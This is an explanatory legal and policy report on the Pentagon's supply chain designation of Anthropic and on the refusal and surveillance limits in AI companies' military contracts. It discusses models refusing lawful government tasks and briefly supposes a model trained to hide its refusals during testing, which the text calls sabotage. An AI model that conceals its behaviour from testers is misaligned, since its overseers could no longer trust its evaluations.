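Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, accepted a similar argument. Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The disagreement over Claude's use in an overseas operation had then left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed.

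Katsas's reasoning started with Anthropic's control over training. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. But the company still decides how each new model behaves, and the majority found this sufficient, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's concern that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" because Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its contract through training.

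The court then had to decide whether this kind of training counts as "manipulating" a product. Anthropic argued that a definition listing sabotage and malicious functions must be about people with bad motives. The majority disagreed, holding that "manipulate" does not always imply bad intent and that the statute addresses what a supplier does to a product's function, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Katsas had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", as quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). But because Anthropic openly restricts what Claude will do, he considered the manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk.

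The difference in wording between the two statutes supports his reading. Congress wrote "adversary" in 2010 and "any person" in 2018, and judges usually assume that it changes its words for a reason. The definition also includes extracting data, which a supplier might do without meaning any harm. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and judges often read the last item in such a list as similar to the others. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

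A more practical problem is that the majority's reading would treat every major AI developer as manipulating its products, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. It would also cover many makers of ordinary software. An agency would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would work. Those findings would be suppliers' main protection, but a court that defers to the secretary on national security is unlikely to examine them very closely.

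The factual argument also has a weak point, because the refusals Lin examined occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which did not use Claude Gov, and the two limits existed only in the Pentagon's contract. Anthropic could train a future model to refuse autonomous targeting, but the Pentagon would probably notice an open refusal during its tests and could decline to deploy the model. A refusal designed to escape the tests would be much more dangerous, but it would be sabotage, and nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic planned any.

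Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. He wrote that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and given it a fair chance to object. That chance came after the exclusion had taken effect. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that Anthropic reported receiving the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration only on June 4. The majority treated procedural failings as harmless, reasoning that earlier notice would not have changed Hegseth's mind. Lin had rejected much the same argument because Hegseth's commitment to a decision did not show what he would have done with better information.

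On free speech, the D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin had considered different speech, Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's demand. Even if Hegseth didn't care about Anthropic's views on regulation, he could still have punished the company for embarrassing him. The D.C. Circuit was also reviewing only Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work, which the company's refusal to sign could easily explain. Lin's case also covered a boycott by private companies and a ban at agencies with no role in defence, which a contract dispute explains much less well.

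### Henderson's dissent

At the May 19 hearing, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, appointed by George H. W. Bush, said she saw no evidence of malice and none that Anthropic posed a supply chain risk, according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

In her dissent, she argued that the Pentagon had read section 4713 too broadly. She thought Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. MeriTalk quotes her as writing that, under the majority's ruling, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

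The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic did fall within the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. This is almost certainly a slip for "did not", since her own words and her comments at the hearing indicate the opposite. The same page cites the ruling as both 192 F.4th 537 and 147 F.4th 537. The first is probably correct, because Lin's order cites volume 150 of that series for a 2025 case and volume 178 for a 2026 one, which suggests that volume 147 is too early.

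Her objection matters for other developers because the statute can affect a company that has done nothing in secret. A supplier that hides its restrictions and one that explains them in the contract would both count as manipulating the product. Katsas could reply that a system that refuses to fire puts soldiers in the same danger whatever its maker's reasons. But the army can plan around a restriction it knows about, which is a good reason to treat the two suppliers differently.

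### Threats that work through other companies

Besides retaliation law, which deals with punishment for speech, a related group of Supreme Court cases deals with officials who try to silence a speaker by threatening the companies it depends on. The earliest important one is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done. The commission could not ban books, but distributors stopped selling the listed titles, and the Court held that the commission's conduct was unconstitutional censorship by informal means.

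In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group accused a New York financial regulator of pressing insurers to stop working with it. She had allegedly offered to go easier on one insurer's unrelated violations if it cut ties with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the claim to proceed, holding that officials may criticise a speaker and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not threaten legal punishment to suppress its views.

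Hegseth's order to contractors resembles both cases. He told thousands of companies to stop dealing with Anthropic, and each could have lost a contract by refusing. Lin cited *Vullo*, but only to show that an attack on a company's business relationships can still raise a free speech claim. She did not need the coercion cases because she had already found retaliation. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026), a free speech group, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in her court with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the libertarian Cato Institute and others.

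The coercion cases could matter more when officials leave less evidence. For example, an official might phone a cloud provider and hint at an investigation unless the provider drops a developer that has criticised the Pentagon. A court would have no order or designation to strike down, but the developer could still sue over the threat under *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*. It would have to find out about the call, prove what the official said, and show that the official was trying to suppress its speech. If the official only wanted different contract terms, these cases might not help, because no court has yet held that a usage policy is speech.

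### What remains in force

The California judgment set aside the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's boycott, and Lin also decided to grant Anthropic a permanent injunction. She refused the government's request for a seven-day delay. Agencies may still drop Claude for other lawful reasons, but those she ruled against can't do so simply to carry out Trump's order. Nothing further had happened in the California case by mid-October, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

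The section 4713 designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. An engineering firm could use Claude to design a bridge for a city but would have to use another model for a naval dockyard. The firm can't rely much on the Justice Department's assurance about writing software under a general licence, because that assurance concerned the designation that Lin struck down. The firm may also have to certify that no Anthropic product is involved, including in tools it buys from others.

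On October 13, Anthropic asked the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's argument that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the statute's notice rules, that the ruling conflicted with the court's own due process decisions, and that the majority had ignored plain evidence of retaliation.

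Foretek reported that the government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. That argument is hard to accept if the statute now covers any supplier whose product has built-in limits. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on November 20. Agreeing to rehear the case would not by itself suspend the designation, so Anthropic would probably remain excluded from Pentagon work until the full court ruled.

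## What did other developers agree to in their contracts?

xAI, OpenAI and Google each accepted the "all lawful uses" clause that Anthropic had refused. By May 2026 at least five more companies had signed agreements for classified work on what seem to be similar terms. OpenAI and Google also got language about surveillance and autonomous weapons. Google's probably does not bind the Pentagon, and much of OpenAI's only requires the Pentagon to follow rules that already apply to it.

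In July 2025 the Pentagon signed similar agreements, worth up to $200 million each, with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes for military use. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of this paperwork, much of it redacted, which the site obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. All four companies agreed to help refine models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". Anthropic therefore had no general objection to military autonomy. The companies' positions diverged in 2026, when the Pentagon wanted to move their models onto classified networks under new terms.

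### xAI and OpenAI

xAI signed first. On February 23, the day before Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) cited a defence official who confirmed that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for its Grok model. The text is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it contains any limits. The Pentagon still needed other suppliers, because few people thought Grok could fully replace Claude.

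On the evening of February 26, the day Amodei published his refusal, Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* quotes him as opposing AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and as wanting humans involved in high-stakes automated decisions. He also wanted a deal, and planned to ask for a contract covering every use except those "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", such as domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons.

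Anthropic had asked the Pentagon to give up some lawful uses. Altman's exceptions covered uses that were already illegal or technically unsuitable, so the Pentagon could accept them without conceding that a supplier may forbid something lawful. That probably made his offer easier to sign. But the exceptions would not prevent surveillance that is legal and can be run in a data centre, which was Amodei's main worry.

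OpenAI reached its agreement the next day, within hours of the blacklisting. Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes part of the text. The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes", but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. In intelligence work, the Pentagon's handling of private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the main surveillance statutes and the department's own directives. The first version also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities".

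Fortune (2026) reported that some legal and policy experts saw a possible gap, because the law on large-scale analysis of Americans' data is unclear. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, conceded that the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance.

On March 2 OpenAI announced two additional sentences for its Pentagon contract. The first bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". The second records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through the use of commercially bought personal information. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use its services.

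That exclusion may be narrower than it seems. Poulson found in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI had a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command at the time of the announcement. The contract doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement, because Cyber Command is a military command rather than an intelligence agency. But the command works closely with the NSA, and Paul Nakasone, now on OpenAI's board, used to run both at the same time.

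OpenAI also relies on safeguards outside the contract wording. The military can reach the model only through the cloud and cannot install it on a device such as a drone. OpenAI runs what it calls a "safety stack" and says it keeps full discretion over it. The stack includes classifiers, which are separate programs that check for forbidden uses. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".

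The contract papers support part of this account. A version dated February 27 provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. Their stated job is to help government staff set up and use the system. The government redacted all of the next section, "System Oversight", so it is unclear whether anyone from OpenAI can stop a forbidden use. An engineer sent to make the product work for a commander may also be reluctant to report that commander.

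### The disputed refusal clause

Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates" in a contract document with the version number P00003. In a separate document signed on February 6, OpenAI and the government appear to have agreed to an expanded version with the same number.

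An OpenAI spokesperson said that the Pentagon proposed the phrase in an early draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed contract leaves it out. A Justice Department lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew that statement and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

Some of the evidence counts against OpenAI. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the release is marked as a draft. But agencies sometimes release the wrong file, and two drafts of an amendment could easily carry the same number, so the documents don't settle who is right. OpenAI's own account does confirm that the Pentagon asked for fewer refusals, a change to how the model behaves and not just to what the contract permits. The General Services Administration put a similar demand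 into its draft clause in March.

### Google

Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported that Google signed on April 27. A Pentagon official confirmed the deal, and Google said it had amended an existing contract to give the Pentagon API access, which lets the Pentagon's own software send requests to a model. Google has not published the text, so the wording comes from The Information, which relied on a person familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify that report, according to an account in The Jerusalem Post, but a source separately confirmed the "all lawful use" standard to Axios for *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

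According to these accounts, the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". Both sides agree that the system is not meant for, and "should not be used for", domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, and it has no right "to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions.

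Google can therefore complain about a use, but it apparently can't stop a lawful one. It might have an argument against an unlawful use, since the reported clause denies it a veto only over lawful decisions. But the Pentagon's lawyers would decide first whether a use was lawful, and Google might never hear about it.

Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who had studied the Defense Production Act threat, wrote that "should not" puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* also quotes his view that Google appears to be obliged to remove technical safeguards that get in the way of a lawful purpose. That duty matters more than the wording "should not", because a filter on an ordinary commercial model might block a request even if the contract allowed it, whereas Google seems to have promised to help remove such filters. In The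 Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, says that "appropriate human oversight" need not mean a person intervening between the choice of a target and the order to fire.

Google may have asked for stronger restrictions than it got. Eleven days before the signing, *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings* (Host, 2026) relayed reports that Google had proposed restrictions on domestic surveillance and on autonomous weapons without a human in the loop. These reports paraphrase the proposal, so its actual wording may have been as weak as the contract's.

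Google told the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*) that it was responsible to offer its commercial models on "industry-standard practices and terms", and mentioned work such as logistics, translation and cybersecurity. The phrase "industry-standard" shows how quickly the terms had spread. Around the time of OpenAI's deal, thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts* had called "all lawful use" "highly unusual language". By late April, two of Google's rivals had accepted it and the government had punished another for refusing. Fortune (2026) noted the argument that refusing might have brought Google serious legal and business risks.

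Those risks help explain why Google signed, but not why it accepted weaker terms than OpenAI, which said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms. Perhaps Google bargained less hard, or the Pentagon had become less flexible once it had more suppliers.

### The companies that signed in May

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their systems on classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026). The companies were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, the startup Reflection and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* also lists Oracle. OpenAI said its agreement was the one it had already announced.

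The public knows very little about the other terms. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) cites a person familiar with one agreement, who did not name the company. The person said the agreement included language on human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and required the military to use the tools consistently with constitutional rights and civil liberties. The Constitution already binds the military, so the requirement on rights and liberties may add little. Whether the oversight language is enforceable depends on wording nobody has published.

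Amazon and Microsoft had worked on classified systems for years, and it was not clear how much the new agreements changed. Nvidia and Reflection present a different problem because they make open models, which a customer can run on its own computers, inspect and modify. If the Pentagon runs such a model itself, the developer can't rely on cloud controls or filters, because the Pentagon can take them out. Any limit would then depend entirely on the contract or licence. (Reflection had not yet released a model when it signed.)

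### Three ways to write a limit

Anthropic's two limits were flat prohibitions, which forbid a use even if the law allows it. OpenAI's weapons clause is a promise to follow existing law and policy, so it forbids only what some other rule already forbids. Google's reported clause is a statement of intent, which describes what the parties expect without requiring it.

| Form | Who interprets it | What happens if the law changes | What the developer can do about a forbidden use |
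|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prohibition | The agency at first; a court or tribunal if there is a dispute | The limit stays until both sides amend it | End the contract or claim a breach |
| Promise to follow law and policy | Mainly the government's lawyers, unless a dispute reaches a court | The limit changes too, unless the contract fixes the rules as of a certain date | The same, but only after showing that the government broke the underlying rule |
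| Statement of intent | Either side, with little legal effect | Very little, since nothing was binding | Object, or decline to renew |

A flat prohibition can still be unclear. For example, the parties can disagree over how many people must be monitored before surveillance counts as "mass", which is the grey area that Pentagon officials complained about. And if a use that worried the developer becomes safe, both sides have to renegotiate the contract to allow it.

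If the government promises in a contract to obey the law, the developer can end the service when the government breaks the law, provided that the developer finds out. It doesn't have to show that it was watched itself. People who suspect that the government is watching them often can't sue, because they can't prove it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law for roughly this reason. The promise also becomes stricter without renegotiation when Congress tightens the law.

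A statement of intent might help a court interpret an ambiguous clause elsewhere in the contract, or give an official who has doubts something to cite in an internal argument, but a developer that wants to prevent a particular use shouldn't rely on it.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

OpenAI's weapons clause depends heavily on Pentagon policy. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator.

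The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires that their design allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The military must test the weapons rigorously, and senior officials must approve most new types before development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it when the military need is urgent.

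A human does not have to approve each shot. Suppose a commander sends 30 drones to destroy any tank they find within a marked five-kilometre square over the next hour. The commander has chosen the kind of target, the area and the time, but nobody approves each attack. The Pentagon could decide that the commander had exercised an appropriate level of judgment.

OpenAI's clause applies where law or policy "requires human control". In international talks on autonomous weapons, US officials have preferred "judgment" to "control", partly because a commander can exercise judgment without controlling every strike. On a strict reading, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons might therefore never trigger OpenAI's limit. OpenAI presumably intended a more generous reading, which treats the two words as equivalent. Even so, the Pentagon writes the directive, and in his June memorandum Trump told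 the Pentagon to update it.

### An example: buying location data

Suppose a Pentagon office that is not an intelligence agency buys a year of phone location records covering 200,000 people in an American city. The data brokers have removed the names. The office asks a model to identify each phone's owner from where the phone is at night, then to write a profile of that person's job, religion, medical visits and attendance at protests.

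The government could argue that this is legal. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a person's location history. But in a 2021 memo to Congress, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, said the ruling did not require a warrant for data it bought commercially. The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

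The office would very probably be in breach of a flat ban on mass surveillance of Americans. It might reply that it was only analysing records it already owned, so a careful drafter would explicitly mention profiling and purchased data. The developer could end the contract, and would keep that right even if Congress later authorised such projects.

Under a promise to follow the law, by contrast, the office could go ahead if the government's lawyers took the same view as the 2021 memo, and the developer would have to prove them wrong before it could claim a breach. OpenAI's original clause on "unconstrained monitoring" might not help much, because a search confined to one city and approved by a supervisor is constrained. If Congress later required a warrant for such purchases, however, the promise to follow the law would forbid the project.

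Under Google's reported wording, the office would be using the system for something it "should not be used" for, but Google would have no clear claim for breach. The office might even deny going against the statement. If "appropriate human oversight" applies to surveillance as well as weapons, an analyst who reads the profiles might satisfy it. If Gemini refused the task, the office could ask Google to help adjust the filters.

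OpenAI's March amendment is much closer to an outright prohibition. The office would be deliberately monitoring Americans with commercially acquired data, which is almost exactly what the new sentence describes. The Pentagon could argue that the phrase "consistent with applicable laws" means the amendment prohibits only what the law already does. But the mention of commercially acquired data would then have little purpose, and courts usually avoid readings that make part of a contract pointless.

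The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a bigger loophole. If the office were looking for a foreign spy's contacts, it might profile thousands of Americans and call this incidental.

### Do OpenAI's limits add much to existing law?

Critics say the limits in OpenAI's contract add very little. Tech Policy Press argued that OpenAI treats legal compliance as a sufficient safeguard, although the Pentagon's demand implied that some domestic mass surveillance is legal. *All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the contract's wording, found wide loopholes in the laws on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and pointed out that the Pentagon can change many of the rules itself. These objections are strongest against the weapons clause and the original surveillance wording. The March amendment partly answers the surveillance objection, but OpenAI did not announce a similar change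 on weapons.

OpenAI says its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen the limits. Astral Codex Ten doubts that contract law usually works this way. Permission to use a model for "all lawful purposes" would most naturally cover whatever is lawful at the time of use.

The published text supports OpenAI on only one point, the testing of autonomous systems, where it cites the version of Directive 3000.09 dated January 25, 2023. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. The years in the names of the surveillance statutes, as in "FISA Act of 1978", are when Congress passed them. Congress has amended that act many times, and the parties can't have meant to restore the original. The full contract may contain a clause that fixes the date for all of these laws and policies, but OpenAI has not published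 one. When The Intercept (2026) asked for specific contract language in March, a spokesperson sent only links to Altman's public statements.

The technical safeguards are a better answer to the critics, because a filter can block a request even if the lawyers disagree about the contract. A model that runs only in the cloud can't guide a drone that has lost its radio link, so OpenAI is right that cloud-only deployment makes some autonomous weapons impractical. But a cloud model could still choose targets and send them to connected weapons, or to an officer who approves each one in a few seconds. The location-data project would run entirely in a data centre, so cloud-only deployment wouldn't prevent it. To stop it, OpenAI would need a classifier that recognises bulk profiling, or a cleared employee who notices it and has the authority to act.

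OpenAI also criticised other developers for reducing their models' guardrails and relying mainly on usage policies. The criticism had some merit in the case of Anthropic, which had firm contract terms but no technical way to enforce them. OpenAI accepted looser terms on weapons and says it kept more technical control. If it uses that control strictly, its arrangement could prevent more misuse than Anthropic's did, but outsiders can't check how strictly it does so.

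Recent legal developments make that control less secure. Under Trump's June memorandum, companies must not be able to degrade or modify the military's AI systems without the government's approval. If an updated OpenAI classifier began to block lawful searches, officials might say the company had broken this rule. In September the D.C. Circuit held that Anthropic's training restrictions counted as manipulating its product. A filter that blocks a military user's lawful activity looks similar, so the Pentagon could threaten OpenAI with the same designation if it disliked the filter.

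### Enforcing a limit on classified use

A developer can't end a contract over a violation it never learns about. According to The Intercept, Amodei told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. He may have been telling the truth, because Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon does with its models. Before Google signed, more than 600 of its employees wrote in a letter that the company could avoid helping with harmful uses only by rejecting all classified work, since it would have no way of knowing about them.

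OpenAI's cleared staff should see more than Anthropic's could. But a clearance gives access only to the information needed for a particular job, so an engineer helping one command may know nothing about a project at another. An engineer who did see a violation could not legally describe the classified details to colleagues without clearances, so OpenAI's executives might have to decide whether to end the contract based on a warning they could not fully examine.

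Going to court would be difficult for similar reasons. The government can ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, and the developer might be unable to prove its case without that evidence. OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms, but it would then lose the contract and might provoke the government. After what happened to Anthropic, a developer might prefer to raise a suspected violation quietly and accept the Pentagon's assurance.

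An independent auditor with the right clearances could check the usage logs and tell the developer whether the military had broken a limit, without revealing any operation. OpenAI's redacted "System Oversight" section may contain such an arrangement. The Intercept found no such section in the Google and xAI papers it received, but that is weak evidence about their classified agreements, because in September the site was still waiting for the government to release them.

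## What did Anthropic's investors do during the dispute?

Most of Anthropic's investors seem to have wanted a settlement with the Pentagon. In late February and early March 2026, some complained about how Amodei dealt with officials, some contacted people they knew in the administration, and many said nothing in public. None of the main press reports describes an investor asking Anthropic to drop the two limits. Those reports appeared on March 4 and 5 and relied heavily on anonymous sources.

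Reuters wrote that investors were pushing to "de-escalate", a word that could cover very different requests. They may have wanted Amodei to call Hegseth and stop giving interviews, or to give up a safety commitment by signing the Pentagon's final offer.

### 1789 Capital

One potential investor turned Anthropic down before Hegseth issued his ultimatum. While raising $30 billion early in the year, Anthropic approached 1789 Capital, a pro-Trump venture capital firm where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. The firm considered investing at least $100 million but declined for ideological reasons, according to a February 18 Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. People familiar with the decision said the firm's concerns included Anthropic leaders' past criticism of Trump, the former Biden officials on Anthropic's staff and the company's lobbying for AI regulation.

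Some later accounts say the Pentagon dispute caused the firm to withdraw. The Journal's sources did not mention the two limits, although their list may have been incomplete and the dispute was already under way. Omeed Malik, 1789's president, mocked Anthropic at a defence technology event on February 17 while talking about companies that had not embraced military work. He evidently disliked Anthropic's position by then, but that doesn't establish why his firm had turned down the investment.

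The decision had little effect on Anthropic. Even $999 million would have been only about 3 percent of the round, and Anthropic raised the full amount from others, including Peter Thiel's Founders Fund and GIC, which invests money for Singapore's government. There is no report that 1789 offered to invest if Anthropic changed its policies.

### Did anyone ask Anthropic to drop the limits?

The fullest account is Reuters' *Anthropic investors push to de-escalate Pentagon clash over AI safeguards, sources say*, which cites seven people familiar with the matter. Amodei discussed the dispute with major investors and partners, including Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Two venture capital firms, Lightspeed and Iconiq, were in contact with Anthropic executives. Investors told the company that they still supported it but wanted a solution. They were mainly trying to prevent a ban on Claude at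 every Pentagon contractor, because about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses.

A solution would probably have required new contract wording, since the Pentagon was insisting on "all lawful uses". Some of these investors might have accepted weaker limits, and may have told Amodei so privately. But others told Reuters that he could not be seen to give in, because giving in would alienate employees and the consumers his stance had attracted to Anthropic. These investors had a commercial reason to want the limits kept, even if they also wanted the dispute to end.

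*Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) reports conflicting opinions from six people who had invested in Anthropic. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap "did not agree" with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but said America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with far fewer constraints. Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital had published a defence of Amodei in Italian. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help Anthropic, and said Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't.

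Tohme and Russell gave a reporter their opinions, and there is no report that either asked Anthropic to change anything. They would have had little influence anyway, because Anthropic had roughly 270 investors besides its largest ones, and some of those interviewed had invested only indirectly, through vehicles that pool several people's money. Coverage of the most influential investors relies almost entirely on anonymous sources.

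The makeup of Anthropic's investors may also help explain why so few of them openly opposed the limits. Many early investors had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and others were Europeans with less sympathy for the Pentagon. Mathews described one who had decided at a dinner in 2023 that Amodei was truly frightened of AI's risks. Anyone who strongly objected to the company's views could have declined to buy shares, as 1789 did.

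### Complaints about tone

The evidence that investors wanted a change of tone is stronger. Some told Reuters they were frustrated with Amodei for antagonising Pentagon officials instead of cultivating them. "It's an ego and diplomacy problem," said one person briefed on the matter. Russell made a milder complaint under his own name, saying he was disappointed that national security matters were being aired in public.

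Better diplomacy probably could not have saved the two limits, because Hegseth's January order applied to every supplier. But diplomacy might have reduced the punishment, since Michael and Hegseth both held Anthropic's public statements against the company. The investors therefore had a reasonable point about Anthropic's interests, even though Judge Lin later ruled that punishing the company for its public criticism was illegal.

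Anthropic softened its tone in one respect. In the internal memo that leaked on March 4, Amodei had written that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not donated to Trump. Newcomer, a newsletter about venture capital, reported that week that the company had apologised. Nobody has shown that investors asked for the apology, and Anthropic, which was still negotiating, had its own reasons to apologise.

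Anthropic did not soften its position on the limits. After Hegseth's announcement on February 27, it promised that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change that position. On the evening of March 3, Amodei told investors that the company would keep working towards a solution with the Pentagon. The two promises were compatible because he still hoped for a contract that included the limits.

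### Lobbying the government

Two sources told Reuters that some investors were contacting people they knew in the Trump administration to calm the dispute. The sources did not name the investors or the officials, so it is impossible to tell whether these approaches had any effect.

Trade associations did most of the public lobbying. On March 4 the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Nvidia and Apple, wrote to Hegseth that it was concerned about reports of a supply chain risk designation "in response to a procurement dispute". It warned that the uncertainty could threaten the military's access to the best products, according to Reuters' *Big Tech group tells Pentagon's Hegseth they are 'concerned'* (2026). The letter did not name Anthropic. Hegseth had already signed the designation on March 3.

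The News International's *AI rivalry* described Amazon and Nvidia as major backers of Anthropic and discussed the letter alongside the investors' efforts. But the council represents many companies, including OpenAI, so its letter is weak evidence of what any one member wanted. TechNet, another industry group, joined three other associations in asking the administration to reconsider. The council, TechNet and two other groups later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

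Microsoft took a public position under its own name. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia were expected to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft also builds Claude into products it sells to the Pentagon. On March 10, the day after Anthropic sued, Microsoft (2026) asked Lin to suspend the designation for existing contracts. It objected that the Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude but had given contractors no time. Contractors would have to find every product that used Claude, rebuild some of them and perhaps renegotiate their own contracts.

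Microsoft wrote that the most important reason for a pause was to let the two sides negotiate. It also addressed the limits themselves, opposing the use of AI to monitor Americans en masse and any arrangement in which "autonomous machines could independently start a war". Its position on surveillance closely matches Anthropic's, but its position on weapons is much narrower, because a drone could choose and kill a target without human involvement and still not start a war. Microsoft might therefore have been satisfied with a contract that Anthropic would have rejected. Even so, Microsoft asked for relief from the government's order and did not call on Anthropic in its brief to give up either limit.

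### Amazon and the silent investors

Amazon was more cautious. When Anthropic came up at a meeting between Jassy and Hegseth, Jassy declined to take its side, according to two people briefed on the meeting who spoke to Albergotti (2026) for *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*. Nobody has reported that he agreed with Hegseth. Amazon declined to comment. It had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, the largest user of Amazon's Trainium AI chips, but it also sells cloud services to the military and the intelligence agencies, so Jassy had business to protect on both sides.

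Other large investors said nothing in public. One told Albergotti that speaking up might make the administration angrier. Another said that Anthropic had asked them to stay quiet. If so, some of the silence was Anthropic's own strategy, and it is too strong to say that its investors didn't support the company. But the request might not explain what Jassy did in a private meeting.

OpenAI, a competitor, was more outspoken than most of Anthropic's shareholders. Connie LaRossa, who works on OpenAI's national security policy, told a conference on March 4 that the company was trying to get the designation removed.

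### The investors' court brief

A group of investors publicly supported Anthropic in court, but they may not have been investors in Anthropic. On March 13 the Freedom Economy Business Association filed a brief on Anthropic's side in the D.C. Circuit. The signatories included Omidyar Network, the Nathan Cummings Foundation and several smaller investment groups. They filed a longer version on April 22, also signed by the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility and the American Federation of Teachers, a trade union.

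The docket entry for a corrected brief filed on April 28 does not list Omidyar Network. This may be a clerical mistake, because the same entry adds the Institute for Progress, a think tank that had signed a different brief.

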